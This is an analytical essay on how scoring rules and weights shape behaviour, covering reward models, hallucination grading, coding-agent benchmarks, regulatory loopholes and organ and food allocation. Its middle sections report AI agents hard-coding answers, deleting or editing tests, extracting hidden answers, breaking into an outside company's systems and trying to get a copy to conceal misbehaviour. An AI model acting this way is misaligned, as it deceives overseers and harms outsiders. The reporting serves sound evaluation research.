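The experiment used one small model, one reward model and four training runs at each level of the penalty, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often it does. The corrections in the other 25 papers may have worked, since missing evidence in a paper doesn't mean that its correction failed.

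### The voting rule inside a reward model

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has one true score and that raters disagree because their choices are noisy, but raters may also disagree because they want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as who the rater is. They prove that a reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

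Suppose 100 raters have views on three answers. Of these, 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

A reward model can score answer B above answer A even when a majority of raters prefers A. Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 55 per cent prefer A to C, and all of them prefer B to C. The best fit to these comparisons makes each answer's predicted win rates, added up over its rivals, match its actual ones. The resulting scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores predict that 63 per cent of raters prefer B to A, when only 45 per cent do. Because each answer has only one score, B's unanimous win over C also raises its predicted share against A.

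Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. But if the developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have won by 55 to 45. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 55 who rank A first pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 110 for A, 100 for C and 90 for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this incentive to misreport, but their warning comes from voting theory, not from evidence that raters do it.

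Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. Suppose 80 users each lose 1 unit of benefit from an irrelevant paragraph, and 20 each gain 10 from learning about the grant. Including the paragraph gives a net gain of 120, but 80 per cent of raters would vote against it, so the reward model learns to score answers without it higher. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding that richer pupils matter more, and the company may not notice unless someone inspects the reward model for its values.

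Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no statistical method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from raters' comparisons alone, because a comparison does not record how strongly the rater felt. A reward model does get that ranking right when the disagreement among raters is the same kind of random noise for every answer. They also warn that counting strength of feeling gives more power to the people with the most extreme preferences.

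They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 per cent of prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The new model did so for 13 per cent when it ranked answers by the bottom of their range. On harmless questions, it picked the more helpful answer 66.2 per cent of the time, against 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

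Judging a reply by its lowest ratings comes close to giving the most critical raters a veto. This suits cases where they object to serious harm. On political questions, where every substantial answer annoys somebody, it might favour the blandest reply.

### Written principles as the source of the reward

Developers can also write down principles for good answers and reward the chatbot for following them. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chooses between answers using a list of written principles, and its choices replace some of the human raters' choices in training. OpenAI's reward signals include agreement with its Model Spec, according to its account of the GPT-4o update.

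Anyone can read published principles and argue with them, whereas a rater's score doesn't record the reasons behind it. A principle can also rule out an answer that most raters like, as a rule against flattery does, or set a constraint that no other merit can outweigh. Zhou and colleagues argue that a breach of privacy should not become acceptable because the answer is helpful, yet in a weighted sum enough helpfulness can outweigh any breach. They accept that a single score works well where a computer can check the result, as it can with much code and mathematics.

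Zhou and colleagues also note that principles need interpreting, can conflict and have to change when they fail. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether the novel he has worked on for ten years is any good, and it is not. A principle that answers should be kind and honest does not determine how to tell him. The person or language model applying the principle must decide, and a model may have learned from raters who liked flattery. The company that writes the principles also gains power that a large pool of raters, even an unrepresentative one, would have shared. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it was exploring more democratic ways to set ChatGPT's default behaviour.

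Principles also have no effect unless the reward enforces them. The Model Spec discouraged flattery throughout the April update, and OpenAI concluded that stating its goals was not enough. Some testers did notice a problem with the model that no formal test detected. People can recognise a bad answer that nobody thought to forbid, much as a geologist could reject a rock layout that had scored very well. This is a reason to keep human judgement in the process, but not to reduce it to a choice between two answers.

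Zhou and colleagues propose that a system should work out which goals and constraints apply to a request before it compares possible answers. It could also ask a question, admit uncertainty or refuse. They outline how developers might build this, but somebody still has to teach the system to judge which constraints apply.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no chatbot trained by RLHF can be governed by norms, because the training needs a single number. That puts every value on one scale, where no boundary is absolute. Sarma is right about the single number, but designers can also place a constraint outside the score, as the engineers working on encryption did with correctness and security. Sarma would call that a rule and not a norm, because no finite list of rules can anticipate every situation. This is a good objection to relying on such rules alone, but a rule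 can still block the violations its designers foresaw.

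## Test scores as the objective for language models and coding agents

Chatbot developers rely on raters for open-ended questions, but many tasks have results that a computer can check. A mathematics problem may have a known answer, and a program passes or fails its tests. Developers use scores from these checks directly, as the reward in reinforcement learning. They also use them indirectly, when they run several versions of a model on public tests, called benchmarks, and keep the version that does best. A model can't raise these scores through flattery, but someone still has to decide how many points each kind of answer earns.

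### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model gets the highest score under this rule by never admitting ignorance, because a guess with any chance of being right scores more on average than "I don't know". If a model guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers at random, it would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false statements, whereas a model that said it didn't know would score 0. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

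Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. The average score from answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and does better to abstain, while one that is 80 per cent sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and does better to answer.

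The threshold determines how many right answers make up for one wrong one, three at 0.75 and nine at 0.9. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading, which suits uses where a wrong guess harms nobody, such as a pub quiz. Ideally the penalty would match the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the use. A made-up expansion of an acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues doubt that developers would ever agree on one hidden penalty, so they propose stating the penalty in the question, where every model can take it into account. They call this an open rubric. Some exams for people already tell candidates the penalty for a wrong answer, as the American SAT used to.

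### The evidence from benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks answers out of ten. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations (plausible false statements), so it may reward guessing too.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the first three.

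| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other model. Deducting more than about 0.08 of a point per wrong answer reverses the order. With a deduction of 1 point, both models score below zero, so a model that never answered would beat them. Accuracy was not intended to be SimpleQA's main result, but companies often report it that way.

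When the researchers added a note that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8 per cent right, against 20.2 per cent for o4-mini. Its lower score without the note was therefore not due to a lack of knowledge relative to o4-mini.

To test the effect of grading, the researchers also had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. On four leading models, this reduced the number of wrong answers but lowered accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49 to 42 per cent, while its average score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A team that judges its work by accuracy therefore has a reason to reject a change that makes the model more reliable.

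Stating the penalty in the question made the models more cautious, but not cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero on average. Kalai and colleagues also report that, with an open rubric, their method helped even without a penalty. But they changed the method for that condition, which makes the result less impressive, because the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

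These experiments show that accuracy is a poor way to rank models wherever errors do harm. They do not show how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from grading, because neither paper trains the same model under both rules. The papers also trace part of the problem to an earlier stage, when a model learns to predict text. By their calculations, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will probably get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. On this account, later training fails to remove such mistakes because of how models are graded. Later training could remove many of them by teaching the model to abstain, which is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

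There is little sign that graders have changed. The survey of ten benchmarks dates from June 2025, and the 2026 paper repeats it without a new count. Citing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, that paper does mention a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under this score, guessing is worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence, which Kalai and colleagues consider an improvement, though not right for every use. According to the website Live in the Future, the testing company Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate beside accuracy on one of its benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had the highest recorded accuracy on that benchmark, 57 per cent, yet was wrong nearly nine times in ten when it went beyond what it knew. Reporting the two figures separately shows the trade-off but leaves readers to decide how to weigh them.

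An open rubric also may not change how a model behaves in ordinary use. People who ask a chatbot about a medicine do not add that a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model could learn to follow stated penalties and still guess when none is stated.

### Passing tests as the reward for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and edits programs on its own. Developers commonly reward it when its program passes a set of tests, much as GenProg's fitness function did. Each test checks the output for one input. Suppose the task is to square a number, and the tests check that 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. A program that multiplies the number by itself earns the same reward as one that stores those two answers and returns 0 for every other input, because both pass the tests.

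*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often agents do this. The agent had ten minutes for each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Its folder held the problem, a file for the solution, the tests and the program that ran the tests, and it could read and change all of them. It could therefore copy the expected answers into its solution (hard-coding) or rewrite the tests.

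The researchers looked for cheating in three ways. They held back 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and ran them afterwards. They checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files. They also asked language models to read and judge the finished program. A person then reviewed anything that any of these methods flagged.

They tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the attempts divided as follows.

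| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest but wrong | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Hard-coded answers | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Took a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Deleted the test files | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Outright cheating was rare, even though the researchers had made it easy. But Claude Code's rate depends on what counts as cheating. A typical shortcut solved small inputs properly and returned a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. Gabor and colleagues consider this undesirable but not cheating, since it might be the best the agent could do. Counting such shortcuts as cheating raises Claude Code's rate from about 2 per cent to 23 per cent.

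In a separate comparison of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers found no significant change in cheating over time. Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones. But models generally cheat less on problems they can solve, so the newer models may still cheat on harder problems that the benchmark does not contain.

The other nine problems had faulty tests. Some accepted only one of several correct answers, and others contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. The sample is very small, but the pattern makes sense, because some of these problems are almost impossible to pass without cheating.

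### Tests that reject correct programs

SWE-bench Verified, one of the most influential coding benchmarks, also had faulty tests of this kind. Models try to fix real problems in published software, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. Over six months the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were causing the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

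At least 16 per cent of the benchmark's problems are faulty, so a model that solved every problem correctly could score as little as 84 per cent. The true share of faulty problems may be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the ones that models usually pass. But it is probably well below the 59.4 per cent found among the audited problems, because problems that models often fail are more likely to have bad tests.

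A test that requires something the instructions leave out does more damage as a reward than as a measurement. For example, a task might ask for a function to convert temperatures, while its test requires the function to be called "celsius", a name the instructions never give. A model that writes a perfect function under another name gets no reward, while one that finds the expected name by reading the test file gets full reward. Training on this task would therefore favour looking for the answer over solving the problem.

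OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI has since audited SWE-Bench Pro in a similar way.

### Three readings of one model

People who score a test must also decide how to treat any cheating they detect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "50 per cent time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

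METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
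|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The way evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating attempts are discarded (three out of six), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. If the model's limit is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, these tasks are too long for it under the first method, exactly at its limit under the second and comfortably within it under the third.

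The three treatments answer different questions, so more data could not show which is right. A buyer who wants working software has reason to count a cheat as a failure, as METR normally does. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved, so this method can understate its abilities. Counting cheats as successes measures how often the model passes by any means, but exploiting a bug in a test is little evidence that the model could do the 270 hours of work. Discarding the cheats left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, though this option may sound neutral.

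METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals from the general trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. It also notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure partly depends on decisions METR made before the test began.

A month later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI's offices, reports that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. A test score does not measure harm to outsiders, and in this case the attempt to raise the score harmed an outside company.

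### Loopholes in simulated rules

Laws and regulations, like test scores, attach consequences to whatever meets their wording. If a government subsidises firms with fewer than 50 employees, a firm with 90 can qualify by splitting in two. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to such loopholes without anyone asking it to look for them.

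The experiment used 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two recreate real regulations, including an American rule on share trading by company insiders, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented, each with a planted loophole, and the last 20 move the invented systems into imaginary worlds. A fairly small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the scoring criteria and wrote a plan. A second language model simulated the plan's results and scored them, and training made high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system patched the rules to close it, and training continued.

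In the 32 historical systems, the trained model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that the authorities later closed, and about 91 per cent of the strategies it found matched one of these loopholes. The same model without training found 54 per cent, given the same number of attempts in a single batch. Training helped, but the model could already find most of these loopholes without it, perhaps because its pretraining data described them.

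The invented and imaginary systems reduce that worry, but their results are harder to interpret. About a third of the distinct strategies found in them matched no planted loophole. Liu and colleagues count these as new discoveries, but a strategy can also fail to match a loophole because it wouldn't work, and a language model rated the strategies only about 2 out of 4 for feasibility. All the exploits succeeded in a simulator, and nobody has tried them on a real institution.

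The study's most useful finding is that models, which often refuse openly harmful requests, rarely refused when asked simply to get the best outcome under the rules. A company that trained a model on its own profits could make that request without noticing that it was also asking for loopholes.

### What the repairs leave open

Hidden tests are the easiest safeguard against programs that game the visible ones. On EvilGenie's 145 sound problems, no program with hard-coded answers passed the hidden tests. But three of Claude Code's shortcuts did, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. The mathematicians using AlphaEvolve had a similar problem with evaluators that checked a function at a finite number of points. EvilGenie's hidden tests also wrongly flagged four legitimate programs, which each failed one test, typically for being too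 slow. Hidden tests also have to stay hidden, and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions to METR contained exploits designed to reveal them.

Checking for edited test files was of little use in EvilGenie. The check flagged only Gemini CLI, whose programs were correct in every case. Gemini CLI seems to have deleted the test files because it had been trained to clean up after itself.

A model that reads the code can catch a shortcut that passes every test. The best judges in EvilGenie made no mistakes on the sound problems. But there were only 12 confirmed cases to find, and people mostly reviewed programs that some automatic method had already flagged, so the count may have missed cheats that none of those methods detected. EvilGenie's contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues report that judges did much worse in another study, which used the larger programs of SWE-bench. They also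 report that GPT-5 missed one cheat in six, both in their own data and in an evaluation by METR. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which would reward a model for bluffing at length.

Developers can also take points off for cheating, but they can penalise only what they detect. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1 point and a detected one loses 4. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, cheating earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average. The average falls below zero only when the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent. The formula is the same as the one for guessing, with the chance of escaping detection in place of the chance of being right. A model can therefore improve its score either by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better.

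In the simulated rule systems, larger penalties slowed the search for loopholes without stopping it. The patches often closed only the obvious version of a loophole, and the model went on to subtler ones. Liu and colleagues point out that regulators could use the same process to find weak points before others do, though it never stabilised in their simulations.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to penalise what a model writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because a penalty would push the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If a later model cheats much less, METR will want to know whether it has become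 more honest or harder to catch. It says that no ordinary test before release can settle this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

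## Setting the weights: kidney exchange, food donations and lung allocation

An examiner who deducts points for wrong answers can decide how much an error counts relative to a right answer without consulting anyone, and the staff of X can do the same for likes and replies. Some designers have instead tried to choose weights openly, through a public survey, a vote among the people involved or a published formula. Others prefer to find the best available compromises first and then let people choose among them.

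### Survey answers as kidney weights

Many people who need a kidney have a relative who would give one but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange matches two such pairs so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. It can also arrange loops of three or four pairs. Loops stay short because all the operations must happen at once, so that no donor can back out after their relative has received a kidney. An algorithm picks the set of swaps with the highest total weight, and a committee usually sets the weights.

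Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to derive weights from the public's judgements. They first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to name four attributes that a kidney policy morally should consider and four that it should not. They kept the three with the most mentions in favour, which were age (80 in favour, 10 against), health habits such as drinking (53 and 5) and general health (44 and 9). They admit that using age as an example in the instructions probably raised its total. They also suspect that more people would have accepted criminal record, which only nine proposed, if the survey had asked about it directly.

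The researchers then gave each attribute two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk once a month or five times a day before diagnosis, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. There were therefore eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose who should get the kidney in every pair. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula, which also underlies chatbot reward models, to these choices. It gives each patient a positive score, and the predicted share of people who prefer patient A to patient B is A's score divided by the sum of both scores.

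| Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | past cancer | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | past cancer | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | past cancer | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | past cancer | 6% | 0.003 |

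The formula predicts that 81 per cent of respondents would prefer the first patient to the second, since 1 ÷ 1.236 is 0.81. A second version of the model gives each attribute its own effect. Being 70 cuts a patient's score to about 9 per cent of what it would otherwise be, heavy drinking to 13 per cent and past cancer to 29 per cent. The published table seems to print this version's scores beside the wrong patients, because the effects multiply consistently only if the scores are reordered. The survey produced a penalty for drinking, which critics of the UK's liver score say no committee would want to set.

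Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange, ignoring the scores. It then holds that number fixed and searches for the set of swaps with the highest total score. It therefore always chooses three transplants over two, whoever the patients are. The researchers did this because survey respondents had never been asked to weigh two favoured patients against three others.

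They ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. But with the scores, patients of the top type found a match nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. The scores almost only affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps.

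The researchers also replaced the scores with numbers that kept the same order but fell in tiny equal steps, from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed. The two sets of weights can still rank the same swaps differently. Suppose one set of swaps would save a patient from the top row and one from the bottom, and another would save two from the second row. With the survey scores, the first set ranks higher, with a total of 1.003 against 0.472. With the equal steps, it ranks lower, with 1.993 against 1.998. Such conflicts evidently made little difference in the simulations, but they could matter more in an exchange that used the scores for more than breaking ties.

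In that case the survey scores would be hard to defend. The top patient scores four times as much as the second because four out of five respondents would choose her, even if all of them thought it a close call. Freedman and colleagues also say that wide agreement on who comes first does not make one life four times as important as another. They don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange, which they say would require consulting patients, donors and doctors and allowing for more than two ages.

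### A food charity's voting models

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, did consult the people involved. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees decided where each donation went, and on a busy day one employee might handle more than 100. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations got 70 per cent of the donations.

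Scoring food deliveries by distance driven would keep trips short, as volunteers prefer, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipient is often not the neediest. Sending food to poorer areas means longer drives, and the charity may then struggle to find drivers.

The researchers recruited 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting as one a married couple who took part together) and six people from donor organisations. The factors came from earlier interviews and included distance, the poverty rate where the recipient's clients live, and the time since its last donation. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own rule by assigning points to the factors. If this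 changed their minds, they answered a fresh set of comparisons. They then looked at how the program's model and their own rule would decide example cases, and chose the one that better represented their views.

When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings by Borda count, the voting rule that reward models also apply, although nobody chose it for them. An employee sees the top recommendations, with an explanation that includes how each group of stakeholders ranked them, and then makes the final decision.

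When tested on the charity's past donations, the combined algorithm distributed food more equitably than the employees had, without longer drives. Participants felt that their models represented them and considered the result fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in the managers' decisions. However, the favourable opinions came from volunteers who had spent hours building the system, and a test on past records cannot show whether drivers would accept the new trips.

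Only 15 of the 23 participants completed every session, and all but one were white. Nobody who ate the food took part. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for clients, who rarely knew where their food came from, so staff from the recipient organisations spoke for them. Voting therefore still leaves designers to decide who votes and how much each group counts.

Charities have since begun using software that suggests recipients for donations. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a tool that takes into account which organisations have gone longest without a donation and which serve areas with less secure access to food. According to Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms*, deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest doubled after the launch. That is the provider's own figure, and sites selected because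 they had received unusually few deliveries would tend to receive somewhat more even without the tool.

### A published score for lungs

The United States ranks patients for lung offers by a weighted sum with published weights, and the maximum score is 100 points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the national rules, introduced this system in March 2023.

| What the score counts | Maximum points |
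|---|---|
| Urgency, from predicted survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Predicted survival over five years with a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Travel and distance between donor and patient | 10 |
| Blood type that is hard to match | 5 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 |
| Height that makes it hard to find lungs of the right size | 5 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |

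Anyone can see from this table how the score trades one factor against another. Being under 18 counts for as much as four-fifths of the full range of urgency, and having once donated a kidney can offset being less urgent by a fifth of that range. The previous score, which applied within geographical zones, gave urgency twice the weight of survival after the operation. The new score gives both the same maximum and, unlike the UK's liver score, also has explicit terms for access and biological disadvantage.

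To choose the weights, the network's lung committee invited patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the goals two at a time, much as Freedman's respondents compared patients. Analysts simulated how different weights would affect groups of patients, and the network then opened its proposal to public comment. The committee could therefore see who was likely to gain or lose before it settled on the weights.

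The simulations did not prevent a mistake in how the new score treated blood type. Patients with type O can take lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old rules had protected type O patients by ranking people with the donor's exact blood type ahead of those with a different but compatible type. The new score replaced that protection with points, and after the launch type O patients received transplants at a lower rate. In September 2023, about six months after the launch, the network gave them more points.

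Nobody could have predicted this from the published maximum of 5. A type O patient overtakes a type A patient because of the gap between their points, which can be small even when the maximum is large. To judge a weight, people need to know how the points vary among waiting patients.

### People who change their answers

Surveys, votes and pairwise exercises can only supply meaningful weights if people have fairly settled views. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do by asking people which patients should receive kidneys, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the 60 questions in each session recurred every time, with the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their attributes shuffled to make the repetition less noticeable. After excluding people who had answered fewer than 300 questions, the researchers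 analysed 19 people in their first study and 52 in their second.

In the second study, people gave the same answer more than 99 per cent of the time when one patient had a clear advantage. They were less consistent in the hard cases. In one, patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, had waited five years, had an elderly dependant and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three, had no dependants, could work twice as many hours and was obese. Participants chose A 53 per cent of the time, and on average each departed from their own more usual answer about 14 per cent of the time. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to a repeated question.

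A rate of 14 per cent is larger than it sounds, because Boerstler and colleagues measure stability by how often people give their own most common answer. Nobody can score below 50 per cent on this measure, and someone who chose every answer by tossing a coin would score around 60.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' choices over every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 73 to 75 per cent for models of two different people. The 80 per cent figure overstates people's inconsistency, because sixty answers are too few to establish anyone's views. When the researchers ran the same test on an imaginary respondent who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed only about 88 per cent of the time. People's own inconsistency therefore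 accounts for roughly eight points of the disagreement, and most of the rest would have appeared anyway.

People do not seem to have changed their answers out of haste, since in the hard cases they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also wavered more when the weights inferred from their other answers gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that they found these decisions difficult.

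Boerstler and colleagues consider several defences of surveys. One is that someone who regards two patients as equally deserving may pick either one on different days without any change of principle. The researchers accept this but answer that the choice matters to the patients, so a system should at least register when a respondent is indifferent. Another is that individual wavering averages out over many people. That may work for a large majority, but a 53 to 47 split among people who often change their minds is weak grounds for ranking A above B. Averaging can also hide minority views. Finally, a single survey may be enough where one patient has a clear advantage.

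The last reply is of limited help because easy cases provide little information about weights. Nearly everyone would give the kidney to a patient who gains more years and has waited longer, however they weigh years gained against years waited. Only close cases show how people weigh the two, and those are the cases where their answers are least consistent. Repeating the questions, as WeBuildAI's sessions did for some participants, gives people a chance to settle on a view, but the designers then have to decide whether a later answer corrects an earlier one or is only another passing opinion.

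It may also be a mistake to assume that moral views take the form of weights. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) draws on interviews with 20 people about kidney allocation and questions whether moral preferences are stable or well defined enough to fit a formula. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) finds that answers from both people and language models can depend on the wording and response format. Training a model on people's choices brought its answers closer to theirs and made it express indecision more often, but not always in the right cases. A survey that forces respondents to pick a patient cannot record that some of them would rather draw lots.

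### Choosing after the search

If people cannot say in advance how much of one good they would give up for another, they may find it easier to choose between actual results. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other available option is at least as good on every goal and better on one. An optimiser can search for all such options, and people can then choose among them.

Weighted sums are an unreliable way to find that set. Suppose that three policies give two people the following amounts of some good: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal, because a move from any one to another makes somebody worse off. Give the first person's outcome a weight of *w* and the second's a weight of 1 − *w*, with *w* anywhere from 0 to 1. The scores are then

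10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4.

One of the first two is always at least 5, since *w* and 1 − *w* cannot both be below a half. So no weighting selects (4, 4), although it is the best policy for whoever is worse off. A committee that tried every weighting and looked at the winning policies would not learn that this compromise existed.

Fonseca and Fleming (1995), in *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization*, describe the general rule that if the best trade-offs form a curve that bends inwards, no set of weights can reach the part inside the bend. They add that the bend depends on how people measure the goals. Taking the square root of each amount above changes the policies to (3.16, 0), (0, 3.16) and (2, 2). With equal weights, the compromise now scores 2 and the other two policies score 1.58 each. Taking square roots is itself a value judgement, because it counts the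 first units a person receives for more than later ones.

The limit matters less when a decision recurs. A town that alternated between the first two policies would give each person an average of 5, which is better for both than 4. Alternating is impossible when a decision is made only once, such as who receives a particular liver or where a railway runs.

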